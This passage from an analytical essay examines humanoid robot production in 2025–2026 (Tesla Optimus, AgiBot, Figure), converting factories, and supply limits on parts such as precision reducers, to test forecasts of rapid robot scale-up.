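|---|---|---|
| Tesla, 2025 | 5,000 | no published total; still hand-built in January 2026 |
| Tesla, 2026 | at least 50,000 | a few dozen a week in spring, several hundred a week in August |
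| Agility | 10,000 a year | 150–500 a year |
| Figure | up to 12,000 a year from its first line | no published total |
| UBTech, 2026 | 5,000 of its Walker S factory model | about 4,100 humanoids of all models by September |

Early in 2025 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, announced a target of 10,000 Optimus robots for that year, according to Phonandroid's *Elon Musk reconnaît que les robots Optimus n’ont encore aucune utilité* (2026). The reported target soon fell to 5,000, with at least 50,000 to follow in 2026. But according to Mint's *Inside Elon Musk’s Optimus robot project* (2026), workers were still making each robot by hand in January 2026. In the spring of 2026 Tesla was making a few dozen a week, a rate of about 2,000 a year.

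Output then rose roughly tenfold by August, according to reporting by The Information cited in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026). Managers hoped to pass 1,000 a week by the end of the year. Even at 1,000 a week for the whole second half of the year, Tesla would have built only about half of the 50,000. Tesla announced in October that production had begun on its high-volume line in Fremont, California. Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) notes that Tesla has still not published how many robots it has made.

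Tesla's next target is 20,000 robots a week, or about a million a year, by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026). That would be a 50-fold rise in 16 months from around 400 a week in August 2026, with output doubling about every three months. American heavy-bomber production took three years to grow by the same factor. Musk expects a slow start. In cash.ch's *Musk schwärmt nach Tesla-Gewinneinbruch von Robotern* (2026), he says that reaching 20,000 a week will probably take at least a year, perhaps a little longer, and that parts of the design are still changing. Design changes were one cause of the delays at Willow Run.

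If Tesla makes several hundred robots a week, its quarterly output is about the same as Unitree's quarterly shipments. Counterpoint doesn't list Tesla among the five largest firms, probably because Tesla keeps its robots, so they count as output but not as shipments.

The other American firms are much smaller. Agility, which makes a warehouse robot called Digit, produces at most 5% of its target, according to Denain and Rivière's figures. Figure, a Californian start-up, announced its production line, with a planned capacity of 12,000 robots a year, in March 2025. WAM reports that AgiBot and Unitree shipped far more robots than Tesla, Figure or Agility in the first half of 2026, but gives no numbers for the American firms. Planned capacity is how many robots a company could make if it had the parts and the orders, and Agility and Figure probably don't have enough orders.

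### Who buys humanoids

Entertainment accounted for 33.6% of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint. Research and collecting training data accounted for 27%, guiding visitors in public places 19%, manufacturing 12.8% and logistics 4.9%. Factories and warehouses together therefore received fewer than 4,000 robots. AgiBot alone expects to have about 1,000 robots at the Chimelong theme parks by the end of 2026.

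Smart Analytics Global seems to contradict this, since it assigns more than 70% of shipments to "industrial and commercial applications", but the two firms may be using different labels. Counterpoint's shares for everything except research and data also add up to about 70%, so the figures would agree if Smart Analytics Global counts robots dancing at paid events as commercial use.

Industrial buyers are adopting humanoid robots later than forecasters expected. *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a Counterpoint projection that warehouses, car plants and other factories would have 72% of all humanoid installations by 2027. In the first half of 2026, they received 18% of shipments. Counterpoint now says their use of humanoids is still at the proof-of-concept stage and expects clearer growth in the first half of 2027. Carmakers were among the first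 to try humanoids, but the federation's secretary general told Reuters that their pilots use a few robots per plant, or a few dozen at most.

Price doesn't explain the lack of industrial demand. AgiBot took in about $294 million in the first half of 2026, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* (2026), and shipped 9,700 robots. That is about $30,000 per robot, even if all its revenue came from robot sales. Binder calculates that, at that price, a robot able to replace a worker would pay for itself within weeks. If AgiBot's robots could replace workers, factories would be buying every one the company could make.

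### What the robots can do

The best-documented industrial jobs for robots are narrow. Kommersant's *IFR* (2026) describes a robot at CATL, the Chinese battery maker, that fits connectors on a production line. It has completely replaced manual labour for that step and succeeds more than 99% of the time. At one connector a minute, a 99% success rate would mean that a person or another machine had to deal with a failure every 100 minutes on average.

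Figure reported in 2026 that several of its robots had sorted parcels for about 200 hours, or just over eight days, without a break or any help from operators. That is a fifth of the 1,000 working hours in Binder's payback calculation. The run is good evidence that humanoids can repeat one task for a long time, but weaker evidence that they would be worth buying, which also depends on how many parcels they sorted and how many they got wrong.

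Other robots have regular jobs, but their working hours are unpublished. AgiBot's wheeled models load machines and assemble parts for Chinese electronics and car-parts firms. Galbot's robots have moved from trials to daily work in pharmacies run with Meituan, a delivery company. According to ITHome, shops are a demanding place to start because stock keeps changing and round-the-clock opening exposes faults that laboratory tests miss.

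Robots that a company reports using in its factories may not be doing useful work. In January 2026 Musk conceded that no Optimus was doing useful work in Tesla's factories, according to Phonandroid. Gold (2026), in *Elon Musk is betting Tesla’s future isn’t about cars at all*, quotes him as saying at about the same time that the robots did "some basic tasks in the factory". Both statements could be true if the tasks were practice. By September most of the robots were still used for testing, training and data collection. Those in the factories worked under supervision in closed-off areas, on tasks that engineers had programmed individually.

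### Software or hands?

Companies and researchers disagree about whether software or hardware keeps humanoids from doing more. One test is to have a skilled person operate the robot remotely. If the person can do the job through the robot's arms and hands, the robot needs better software. If not, better AI won't help much until the hardware improves.

The test supports the software explanation for many simple jobs. The International Federation of Robotics says that most current uses of humanoids are specialised and often need a human operator. The body is evidently good enough for those uses, but the robot can't yet manage alone. Denain and Rivière add that better software has often made up for limited hardware. Physical Intelligence, an American robot AI company, has performed high-precision tasks with simple grippers. Denain and Rivière expect much of the early demand to come from warehousing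 and light manufacturing, which don't need fully dexterous hands.

However, people who remotely operate humanoids usually have them hand out drinks or make simple gestures rather than do skilled work such as wiring a car. Binder's strongest examples of skilled remote work, such as surgery, involve instruments designed for that job. These examples support his view that control is the main limitation, but more for specialised machines than for general-purpose hands.

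Tesla's experience supports the hardware explanation. Its engineers have struggled to build a hand as sensitive and dexterous as a human's, and Lambert reports that the hands break and that suppliers can't maintain quality at volume. Musk still calls the hands the hardest part of the design, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. He plans to deliver the first robots to customers in late 2027. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) lists hands, durability and AI as the remaining problems. XPeng and Boston Dynamics face the same problems.

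AgiLink, a hand maker spun off from AgiBot, is much more optimistic. Its chief executive says dexterous hands are at a "tipping point" for use across industry, though he has a commercial interest in saying so. AgiLink has made over 15,000 hands, enough for about 7,500 two-handed robots. AgiBot has built 20,000 robots, so unless it also buys hands elsewhere, most of them have something simpler, which is enough for dancing or greeting visitors.

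Rodney Brooks, the MIT roboticist who co-founded the robot-vacuum maker iRobot, is more pessimistic than either side. In a September 2025 essay, he argued that human dexterity depends on touch, but humanoid companies hope to teach robots dexterity largely from videos of people at work, which don't record touch. Nobody has collected touch data on a scale close to that of the text and images used to train other AI systems. Lichtenberg quotes him as calling Musk's vision of household robots "pure fantasy thinking". Brooks expects successful robots to have wheels and not to look human.

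Brooks's prediction about wheels has held up so far. AgiBot uses wheeled models for its factory work, and firms bought 117,500 professional robots for transport and logistics in 2025, about 17 times the federation's count of humanoids. This is a problem for companies that have committed to legs, but it matters much less for an industrial explosion, which could use arms on wheeled bases. Brooks's argument about touch is more serious for both, since a wheeled robot also needs to feel whether a screw has gone in straight.

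Software and hardware are also hard to separate because each holds back the other. Tesla collects driving data from millions of its cars, but it has no such fleet of Optimus robots. It therefore plans an "Optimus Academy", in which 10,000 to 20,000 robots would practise tasks and produce training data. Robots with fragile hands will collect less data, and without better software few outside customers will buy enough robots to form a fleet. Tesla can build a fleet for its own use instead, which few start-ups could afford.

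Software and reliability seem to be the main obstacles to humanoids moving boxes and loading machines, while robot hands seem to be the main obstacle to finer work. According to Mint, people in car plants still do jobs such as fitting cables and seats because these take flexibility and precision. Assembling a robot involves a lot of similar work, so humanoids could become common in warehouses well before they could make many more humanoids.

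### What the trend means for the scenarios

*AI 2027* and Todd's estimate both assume robots that can do useful work, so factories' lack of interest in 2026 is not evidence against them. The rapid growth in shipments doesn't support them either, because it comes mostly from theme parks, exhibitions and laboratories. Orders from those buyers could level off at a few hundred thousand robots a year, but that wouldn't change what would happen if a robot could replace a factory worker.

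Whether the problem is software or hands would affect the scenarios' timing, though. If the hands need redesigning, that would have to happen before mass production. New aircraft designs in the war typically took longer to reach their 500th delivery than the whole ramp-up takes in *AI 2027*.

Denain and Rivière start from an output of 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027. Shipments in the third quarter of 2026 were equivalent to 64,000 a year. To reach 200,000 in time, output would have to double about every ten months, which is slower than it has grown so far. Entertainment and research buyers might buy enough robots to support that output, but the factories and suppliers would then have been set up to make robots that mostly perform and collect data, and might not suit robots meant to work two shifts a day.

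## Records of building and converting factories

A surge in demand for useful robots would soon use up the capacity of existing factories, and output could then grow only as fast as new ones opened. Tesla's quickest new car plant made its first cars within about ten months of groundbreaking. In 2026 the company cleared out one of its car lines and began making humanoid robots in the same space in under five and a half months. Both times are measured to the first unit, and reaching full output takes much longer.

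### Stages of a factory project

Denain and Rivière consider a factory's production line more important than its building. Engineers have to install and test precision equipment and develop the process, and workers have to learn to run it.

| Stage | What happens | What it can overlap with |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Crews put up the shell and connect power and water | equipment orders, hiring |
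| Equipment orders | Suppliers make the machines, conveyors and test rigs | building |
| Installation | Crews place the machines and connect them | the end of building, one hall at a time |
| Qualification | Engineers run each machine until its parts are reliably good enough | installation elsewhere in the plant |
| Staffing | The firm hires and trains workers | all the earlier stages |
| Rise to full output | Staff fix faults and speed up the line | building the next phase |

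If the firm hires in good time, the wait for the first unit is roughly

the longer of (building, equipment delivery) + installation + qualification

Finishing the building sooner doesn't help if the machines arrive late, as happened at the wartime aircraft plant in Omaha, which had only half its machine tools on the due date. Staffing is easier to fit into the schedule. Denain and Rivière think most of the jobs don't need advanced skills, so a firm could train workers while it builds the factory.

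The last stage can take years. Tesla warns in its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) that installed capacity is not the same as the current production rate. The four plants that make its main cars, the Model 3 and Model Y, could make more than 2.1 million a year in total. They made 443,000 that quarter, which is at most 83% of capacity. Tesla says the main limit on making more cars is battery packs, not assembly lines.

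### New plants

Tesla's Shanghai plant is the usual example of a fast greenfield factory, one built from nothing on a new site. Tesla broke ground in January 2019 and began initial production in October, about nine months later. Denain and Rivière count eight months from groundbreaking to trial cars, while MarkLines' *Tesla* gives ten months for building the plant.

On 3 January 2020, just under a year after breaking ground on its Shanghai plant, Tesla (2020) reported that the plant had made slightly fewer than 1,000 cars fit for sale. Four days earlier, the head of Tesla China had claimed that it was making 1,000 a week, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Says Shanghai Gigafactory Already Producing 1,000 Model 3s Per Week* (2019). If both figures are right, the plant can't have kept up that rate for more than a few days.

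Tesla also reported that its Shanghai plant had demonstrated a rate of more than 3,000 cars a week, excluding battery packs, which it had only begun to make in late December. A demonstration shows how fast a line can run for a short time.

By the end of January 2020, the plant had an installed capacity of 150,000 cars a year, or about 2,900 a week, according to Electrek. Tesla's *Q4 and FY2020 Update* (2021) reports output of over 5,000 a week, a rate the plant reached within 24 months of groundbreaking. It can now make more than 950,000 cars a year only because Tesla kept expanding it.

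Western plants have been slower. Tesla began building its Texas car factory in July 2020, started limited production before the end of 2021 and delivered the first cars in April 2022. That is at most 17 months to the first car and 21 to the first deliveries. Its plant near Berlin took more than two years and opened in March 2022, although Tesla had planned to deliver cars from there in 2021.

Denain and Rivière estimate that most Western factories take two years or more to build and most Chinese ones take 10–12 months. They think 6–9 months would be about right for China if demand were enormous and cost did not matter. The Texas plant was somewhat faster than their Western figure, while the Shanghai plant was at the slow end of their range for the fastest Chinese plants, or just outside it. A six-month build would have to be faster than the example they use. Their range covers only the time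 until new capacity starts up.

### Converting a car line

Denain and Rivière estimate that a complete refit of an American car plant takes 6–10 months. Their example is Ford's 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville, where they estimate that the change from petrol to electric cars takes 8–10 months. They give no dates for the last petrol car or the first electric one, so it is unclear how much of the climb to full output this includes. This change is also easier than switching to making robots, because an electric car still needs stamped panels, a welded body, paint, seats and glass.

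Tesla's plant in Fremont, California, is a closer match. In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Tesla would stop making two of its older cars, the Model S and Model X, and use the space to build its Optimus humanoid robot (Fortune, 2026). City of Fremont's *Fremont Tesla Factory Chosen as Location for Optimus Manufacturing Line* (2026) confirms that only part of the factory is being converted and that the Model 3 and Model Y will still be made there.

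Tesla's last Model S and Model X cars left the Fremont line on 9 May (EVXL, *Tesla Builds Last Model S And Model X At Fremont*, 2026). Tesla took 46 days to strip out the line (Dnistran, *See How Tesla Tore Down The Model S Factory To Build Robots*). Musk had hoped to start making robots in late July or August (Digital Today, 2026), but Tesla was still installing equipment in July. On 21 October, Tesla announced the first production-quality robots from the new lines, and it now lists Fremont as in "early ramp" (Infobae).

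The change from cars to robots therefore took less than five and a half months, slightly faster than Denain and Rivière's range. But part of the work must have been done earlier. Tesla had almost nine months from the announcement to the first robots, and could order or build machines while the old line was still running.

Full output is much further off. Tesla designed the Fremont line for a million robots a year, according to its *Q1 2026 Update* (2026). At 20,000 a week, the plant would need to finish a robot every 30 seconds around the clock. *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026) reports that most of the equipment was in place by October, but that Tesla still had about 10,000 components and production details to sort out.

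Musk estimated that full output would take at least another year, which would put it 17 months or more after the last car, about three times as long as the first robots took. MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* (2026) reports that in December Tesla was still starting up the line, and Musk expected to be making a useful robot at scale around the last quarter of 2027.

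Much of the delay is because the robot is a new kind of product. Musk called Optimus the hardest product Tesla has ever had to scale up, according to AllMind AI's transcript of Tesla's July earnings call. Tesla could buy wheels, mirrors and windshields for its electric cars from existing suppliers, but "with Optimus, there is no supply chain", so Tesla has had to create one or make the parts itself.

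Tesla also makes nearly all of the production equipment, according to 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026). Robot makers can't yet buy a standard production line the way Chinese solar firms could. The second and third lines should be faster to build than the first, since Tesla could copy machines that already work.

Comparing Tesla's second robot factory, in Texas, with its Fremont conversion gives a rough idea of how much time an existing building saves. Tesla was preparing the Texas site by April 2026, and Musk expects production to begin around summer 2027, according to Electrek (2026). That would take about 14 to 17 months, compared with five and a half in Fremont, a difference of roughly nine months to a year. Denain and Rivière see less advantage in converting factories in China, where a new plant can be ready almost as soon as a converted one.

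| Project | Start | Time to first unit | Time to a high rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Shanghai, new car plant | January 2019 | 8–10 months | 5,000 a week within 24 months |
| Tesla Texas, new car plant | July 2020 | 17 months at most | – |
| Ford Willow Run, new bomber plant | April 1941 | 14–17 months | one bomber an hour after 35 months |
| Ford Louisville, petrol to electric cars | – | 8–10 months for the refit | – |
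| Tesla Fremont, cars to humanoids | May 2026 | under 5.5 months | 20,000 a week after 17 months or more (forecast) |
| Tesla Texas, new humanoid plant | by April 2026 | 14–17 months (forecast) | – |

Delays like these are one reason Denain and Rivière lower the 2030 forecast they base on past demand shocks. If demand jumped at the end of 2027, manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building capacity, leaving only about two years of fast growth.

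### Floor space for ten million robots

To estimate how many factories a large robot industry would need, Denain and Rivière start from RoboFab, the factory where Agility makes its Digit robots. It has 70,000 square feet of floor and a target of 10,000 robots a year. They assume that the target is somewhat too high and take 60% of it:

10,000 × 0.6 ÷ 70,000 ≈ 0.09 robots per square foot a year

10 million ÷ 0.09 ≈ 110 million square feet

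RoboFab actually makes 150–500 robots a year, 12 to 40 times fewer than the 6,000 assumed here. At that output per square foot, making ten million robots a year would take 1.4 to 4.7 billion square feet. This estimate is probably much too pessimistic, since Agility seems to be short of orders rather than space. But the 0.09 figure still depends on a company's target and a guess at how far the company will fall short. Denain and Rivière give the figure some support, as they find a similar density for factories that make four-legged robots.

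They equate 110 million square feet with about 20 plants the size of Tesla's Texas factory. That factory has about 10 million square feet of floor, so 11 would be enough. Twenty would be right for plants the size of Tesla's Fremont factory, which has 5.5 million. If this is an error, it makes the task look harder than it is.

The figure of 40,000 construction workers comes from multiplying the 20 plants by 2,000 builders each. With 11 plants, the total would be 22,000. The number of builders per plant matters more than the number of plants, and 2,000 is one round figure for projects that vary widely. Firms would need all these builders at once only if they built every plant at the same time.

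Denain and Rivière's estimate that 40,000 to 120,000 people would run the factories looks too low. Tesla's Texas site employs about 16,500 people, and at the same number per square foot, 110 million square feet of factory space would need about 180,000. The total would be 440,000 at Fremont's ratio and nearly 800,000 at RoboFab's planned ratio of 500 people to 70,000 square feet. Denain and Rivière acknowledge that RoboFab's ratio is higher than a car plant's, but they expect large factories to need fewer people per square foot. Tesla's headcount also includes some office and engineering workers.

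Even 800,000 workers would be fewer than half of the 2.1 million who worked in the American aircraft industry in late 1943. A country that badly wanted robots could find that many workers, but experienced managers and production engineers would be harder to find, as they were during the war.

Musk's planned chip factory in Texas would have around 100 million square feet of floor space, according to Fakti.bg's *Musk announces new timelines for robotaxis, Optimus humanoid and Tesla chips*. He says it could be the largest building on Earth. It is only in early construction, but if Tesla completes it, this single site would have almost as much floor space as Denain and Rivière's whole robot industry.

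### One robot per car, or ten?

The same method gives a check on Todd's estimate that the world's car industry could make about 840 million robots a year. Denain and Rivière put car factories at about 0.1 vehicles per square foot a year. Tesla's plants range from about 0.05 in Texas, which has some new lines, to 0.12 in Fremont before the conversion and 0.17 in Shanghai, so 0.1 is a reasonable average. The calculation for the whole industry is then

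90 million cars ÷ 0.1 ≈ 900 million square feet

900 million × 0.09 ≈ 80 million robots a year

This is about a tenth of Todd's figure. The difference depends mainly on how many robots can be made in the space that now produces one car, which is about one according to Denain and Rivière's densities and about nine according to Todd's calculation by weight. The total floor space hardly matters because it cancels out of the comparison.

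Tesla's plans for Fremont strongly favour Todd's position. The old Model S and Model X line could make 100,000 cars a year, according to Digital Today, and Tesla wants to make a million robots a year in the same space, ten times as many. At 0.09 robots per square foot, that would take 11 million square feet, twice the floor area of the whole Fremont factory. Tesla has to fit robot production into part of that factory, alongside lines that can make more than 550,000 cars a year.

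If the old line took up floor space in proportion to its capacity, it occupied about 850,000 square feet. In that space, the new line would have to make about 1.2 robots per square foot, about 13 times the density that Denain and Rivière assume. Even if the new line had half of the factory, it would need four times their density.

Both densities come from targets that no humanoid plant has met. Agility's is more modest, but its factory is small and was built before anyone had much reason to automate the work. Tesla's comes from engineers who designed a line for mass production, but the company has repeatedly missed its robot targets. Fremont's output in late 2027 should be much better evidence than either. Until then, 80 million is better treated as a cautious estimate for a converted car industry than as a limit.

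The two methods also measure manufacturing difficulty differently. The calculation by weight treats a kilogram of robot as equivalent to two kilograms of car, after Todd's allowance for inefficiency. This probably underestimates the difficulty of making robots because, as commenters on the estimate objected, their motors and joints need more machining. The calculation by floor space treats one robot as equivalent to one car. This seems to overestimate the space needed to make robots, because a person-sized machine takes up less room on the line and doesn't need the kind of paint shop a car does.

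The two methods also count different parts of the industry. A car's 1,500 kg includes everything its suppliers made, so Todd's estimate assumes that suppliers switch to robot parts along with the assembly plants. The floor-space method counts only the assembly plants and assumes the parts will be available. It gives a lower figure even though it leaves out the factories that would have to make the gearboxes. Tesla makes many of its own parts, which takes extra floor space, so its target for Fremont is even more demanding.

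### What a robot maker could reuse

Tesla removed the old Fremont line completely, so the conversion reused little of the equipment. A robot maker converting a car plant can keep the building, power supply, loading docks and surrounding roads. It can also hire workers who know how to run an assembly line and manage deliveries. It has little use for the presses that stamp body panels, the robots that weld them together or the paint shop.

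A humanoid robot factory might cost less to equip than the car factory it replaces, because the robot maker doesn't have to replace some of the car plant's most expensive equipment. A commenter on Todd's post gives the example of the gigapress, a giant machine that casts large sections of a car's body.

The same commenter argues that the first useful robots could be crude. They might need to stay plugged in, work at half speed because of thick fingers, or wear out within a year. Such machines would be easier to make, but if they lasted only a year, the number in use could never exceed the latest year's output.

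Lines that carmakers hardly use are the cheapest to convert. Digital Today reports that the Model S and Model X had recently sold about 30,000 a year, less than a third of what their line could make, so Tesla gave up few sales by converting it. China has much more capacity of this kind. Its plants that can build electric cars could have made about 13 million more of them in 2025 than they did, although some of that capacity went to petrol cars. At slightly under one robot per car, the 13 million would be enough for about 12 million robots a year, the rate in *AI 2027*.

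In the scenario's slowdown ending, car plants have to be converted and reach that rate between about February and the middle of 2028. At Fremont's pace, they would just be finishing their first robots by then. If AI made the work five times faster, the first robots would come after about a month and full output after about three and a half months, so the conversions could meet the deadline. But crews would have to strip out each car line in nine days instead of 46, and engineers would have about ten weeks for the debugging that Musk expects to take at least a year.

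## Counts of parts and materials, and what would run out first

Converted car plants could meet the deadlines in *AI 2027* only if suppliers delivered enough parts. Tesla plans to build a million Optimus robots a year in Fremont. According to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*, each robot has 28 actuators (motors with their gearing) in its body and 50 in its hands. Fremont would therefore need 78 million actuators a year. Some of these use screws or simple gears, but many need precision reducers, and Denain and Rivière estimate that the world makes only about 17 million reducers of that kind a year.

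A component ceiling is the number of robots a year that the world's present output of one part could supply if all of it went to robots:

component ceiling = world output of the part ÷ number of that part in each robot

Denain and Rivière distinguish three types of precision reducer:

planetary: 3 million ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

cycloidal: 2 million ÷ 4 = 500,000 humanoids a year

strain-wave: 12 million ÷ 12 = 1 million humanoids a year

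Each humanoid needs all three in their design, so the lowest ceiling limits the total.

| Part | What it does | Ceiling (humanoids a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | slow down the motors in load-bearing joints such as the thighs | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | do the same in joints such as the elbows | 500,000 |
| Strain-wave reducers | do the same in tight spaces such as the wrists | 1 million |
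| Torque sensors | measure how hard a joint is turning | 1.25 million |
| High-resolution encoders | measure the exact angle of a joint | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | turn rotation into a strong push or pull | 1.5 million |
| Lead screws and ball screws | do the same for lighter loads | 2.5 million |
| Motion controllers | coordinate the motors | 3.75 million |
| Servo motors | drive the joints | 4.5 million |

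Most other parts are far from their limits. Factories make 7 billion cameras, tens of billions of bearings and 30 million tonnes of wiring a year.

Half a million humanoids a year is about 30 times 2025 output, but less than eight times the shipment rate in the third quarter of 2026. If output keeps doubling every seven months, it will reach half a million a year in spring 2028. Reducers could therefore run short even without a sudden jump in demand, unless their makers expand first.

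### How reliable the counts are

CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, points out that good data on robot supply chains don't exist. Most sales are between private companies, which rarely publish their parts lists. For this reason, Denain and Rivière think their figures for motors, screws and sensors are probably too low.

Their figure for strain-wave reducers may be too high. Harmonic Drive, the leading maker, planned to raise its Japanese capacity to 220,000 gears a month, or 2.64 million a year, according to its *Notice Regarding Investment to Increase Production Capacity at Ariake Plant* (2021). Its annual report, Harmonic Drive Systems' *有価証券報告書* (2026), shows that Japan accounts for about 67% of its reducer production by value. If the share is the same by number of gears, the group could make about 3.9 million a year. The Body Problem's *Sinew*, a newsletter essay on robot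 supply chains, puts the group's share of the world market at about 85%. World capacity would then be about 4.6 million a year, and the ceiling would fall from a million humanoids to just under 400,000.

The 12 million figure could still be right if Harmonic Drive's share is closer to a third. Estimates of that share vary, and Chinese makers have grown quickly. But the gap is large enough that strain-wave gears could run out before the other two types. McKinsey also considers them harder to scale up than cycloidal gears, because fewer firms make them and the tolerances are tighter.

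Counts of roller screws differ even more. MarketPublishers' *Global Humanoid Robot Roller Screw Market Growth 2026-2032* reports that manufacturers made about 15,700 screws for humanoids in 2025 and had capacity for 19,000. With at least one screw per robot, the ceiling of 1.5 million robots requires at least 1.5 million screws a year. Both figures could be right if nearly all roller screws go into other machines. The ceiling then depends on how easily the factories making those screws could switch to humanoid versions. McKinsey is pessimistic about this because suppliers and substitutes are few and delivery times are long.

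The ceiling set by servo motors depends on how many each robot needs. At 22 per humanoid, 100 million motors a year would be enough for about 4.5 million humanoids a year. *China's NdFeB output capacity to grow on strong demand*, a report from the commodity-price agency Argus, gives more than 40 motors per humanoid, which would lower the ceiling to under 2.5 million.

### Why precision gears are hard to make

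In a strain-wave gear, the motor turns an oval plug inside a thin, flexible steel cup. The plug pushes the cup's outer teeth into a rigid ring at two opposite points. The ring has slightly more teeth than the cup, so each turn of the motor moves the cup only a little. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring has 202, the motor has to turn 100 times to turn the joint once.

A planetary reducer has a central gear that drives several smaller gears inside a toothed ring. In a cycloidal reducer, an off-centre shaft rolls a lobed disc around a ring of pins. Several lobes carry the load at once, which helps the gear withstand shocks.

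All of these gears need very accurate teeth. *America Cannot Lose the Robotics Race*, an essay from the venture-capital firm a16z, says makers of strain-wave gears must work to within micrometres, which most machine shops can't do. *Humanoid Robots are Moving Fast*, from the machine maker EMAG, lists turning, tooth-cutting and grinding among the steps. Grinding removes the last thin layer of metal and leaves a smooth surface. MTDCNC's *Junker grinding and threading technologies power precision motion in humanoid robotics* adds that even slight vibration or noise can make a humanoid less stable or less acceptable to users.

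Roller screws need precisely ground threads, and humanoid.guide's *The Humanoid Robot Supply Chain Report* (2026) expects grinding to be the main limit on capacity through 2027–2028. It estimates that these screws account for about 20% of the cost of a robot's parts. McKinsey notes that suppliers have to calibrate six-axis torque sensors carefully and have automated little of the work.

A supplier that buys another grinding machine can't sell more gears immediately. Skilled workers first have to set up the machine, measure trial gears and correct for heat and wear. Customers then have to approve the parts. Harmonic Drive Systems warns investors that it may not find enough workers near its plants and that its suppliers may not deliver enough equipment. AI could probably speed up the measuring and adjusting, but the company would still have to wait for the machines.

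Denain and Rivière are fairly optimistic about expansion despite these difficulties. Reducers need micrometre accuracy, whereas computer chips need nanometre accuracy, and reducer factories don't need clean rooms. Chinese makers also accept low profits and work close to their customers, which helps them improve designs quickly.

### How much the design matters

The ceilings are for a cheap or mid-priced humanoid without very dexterous hands. Denain and Rivière estimate that hands like those of the latest Optimus could at least triple the number of reducers per robot. If each robot needed three times as many of every type of reducer, the ceiling would fall from 500,000 to about 170,000.

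They give Optimus about 50 actuators per hand, while McKinsey gives 50 for both hands together. McKinsey's lower number fits the tripling better, since adding 50 reducers to the original 22 makes 72, or 3.3 times as many. If all 50 were strain-wave gears, the supply of that type would be enough for at most about 190,000 robots (12 million ÷ 62 per robot). The limit could be lower still, because fingers need much smaller gears than existing factories mostly make.

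The same supply of parts could make more robots if the robots were simpler. Warehouse robots can often use grippers instead of hands, and a robot on wheels doesn't need reducers for its thighs. Robots can also walk without high-precision gears in their legs. *The Humanoid Actuation Report* (humanoid.guide, 2026) describes a design in which strain-wave gears in the arms reduce motor speed by a factor of 50 to 160, while the legs use large motors with a reduction of only 5 to 10.

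Alden's *The Robot Boom Has a Magnet Problem* explains that many Chinese firms choose large motors because they can get magnets cheaply and save on precision reducers. Western firms more often choose smaller motors with strain-wave gears. Alden estimates that a highly geared robot needs 2 kg of magnets and one with large motors needs 4.5 kg, so a company that uses large motors to avoid a gear shortage may need about twice the weight of magnets.

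Other redesigns save less or are at an early stage. According to Evidence Engineering's *Humanoid Robots in 2026*, one patent from Figure describes 42 actuators in only seven sizes, and another removes the joint that bends the trunk forwards. Removing one joint saves only about 2% of the actuators, but using seven sizes lets suppliers make each size in much larger numbers. In September 2026 Harmonic Drive agreed with another manufacturer to develop a resin strain-wave gear, according to Daiwa Investor Relations' list of company announcements. A resin gear might need less grinding, if it is strong enough to use.

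### Suppliers' expansion plans

Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, enough for roughly 1.5–3 million humanoids a year. After a demand shock, they think output could grow 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5–15 million a year. If that growth came in the three years after a shock at the end of 2027, output would double every 7 to 11 months.

Harmonic Drive's 2021–22 expansion gives some idea of how fast a supplier can add capacity in ordinary conditions. The company planned to raise its Japanese capacity by 47% within ten months of the announcement, a pace that would double capacity in about 18 months. But it only had to add equipment, because it had finished the building in 2019.

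Gear-making equipment was cheap compared with the robots it could supply. Harmonic Drive budgeted 6.5 billion yen for capacity to make another 840,000 gears a year. At the same cost per gear of annual capacity, the equipment to make strain-wave gears for a million humanoids a year would cost about 93 billion yen. At 150 yen to the dollar, that is about $620 million, or 2% of the price of a million $30,000 robots.

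Suppliers have more reason to worry about getting too few orders than about the cost of machines. Harmonic Drive's sales fell 22% in the year to March 2024, and its operating margin fell from 14.3% to 0.2%. In late 2025 it expected humanoid orders of 2.5 billion yen for the year to March 2026, about 4% of its total orders, according to *This Japanese stock is surging on positive outlook for humanoid robot orders* (2025). Management thought humanoid orders might double or triple the following year, which would still be below an earlier target of 10 billion yen.

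Harmonic Drive Systems is therefore expanding cautiously. It plans to raise capacity at its American plant by 33% during 2026, after a 13% increase in 2025, but is investing only enough in its main Japanese plants to maintain their capacity. The company says robots that use AI are spreading more slowly than it assumed in 2024, and it now aims for sales of at least 100 billion yen in the year to March 2031. That is 1.7 times its latest sales, much less than the fourfold growth that Denain and Rivière treat as a minimum for the industry.

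Most of the growth would have to come from other firms, particularly in China. Leaderdrive (绿的谐波, 2026), a Chinese maker of strain-wave gears, reported revenue growth of 47% in 2025 and 43% in the first quarter of 2026. At the 2025 rate, its revenue would double in about 22 months, which is close to the minimum, but it is only about a fifth of Harmonic Drive's size.

Other suppliers are building plants for complete actuators. The Body Problem reports that in February 2026 Thailand approved factories for five Chinese companies that supply parts for Optimus. Some of these companies buy precision parts from Japan and Europe, so more actuator factories won't necessarily increase the supply of gears and screws. The essay cites a US government commission's finding that China imports about 70% of its precision actuators and 90% of its ball screws.

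Figure's *BotQ* claims that the company's suppliers can scale up within four years to make parts for 100,000 robots, or 3 million actuators. If that means 3 million a year, and each actuator uses a precision reducer, one start-up would need almost a fifth of the world's current reducer output.

Alden argues that reducers are not a bottleneck for Western robot makers, which is true at today's output. Calypso Research's *Humanoid Robotics*, an analysis for investors, estimates that even under optimistic assumptions, humanoids would use only 40% of the world's capacity to make strain-wave reducers in the near term. It predicts that parts will limit production later, after robot makers have built enough assembly plants.

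### Rare-earth magnets

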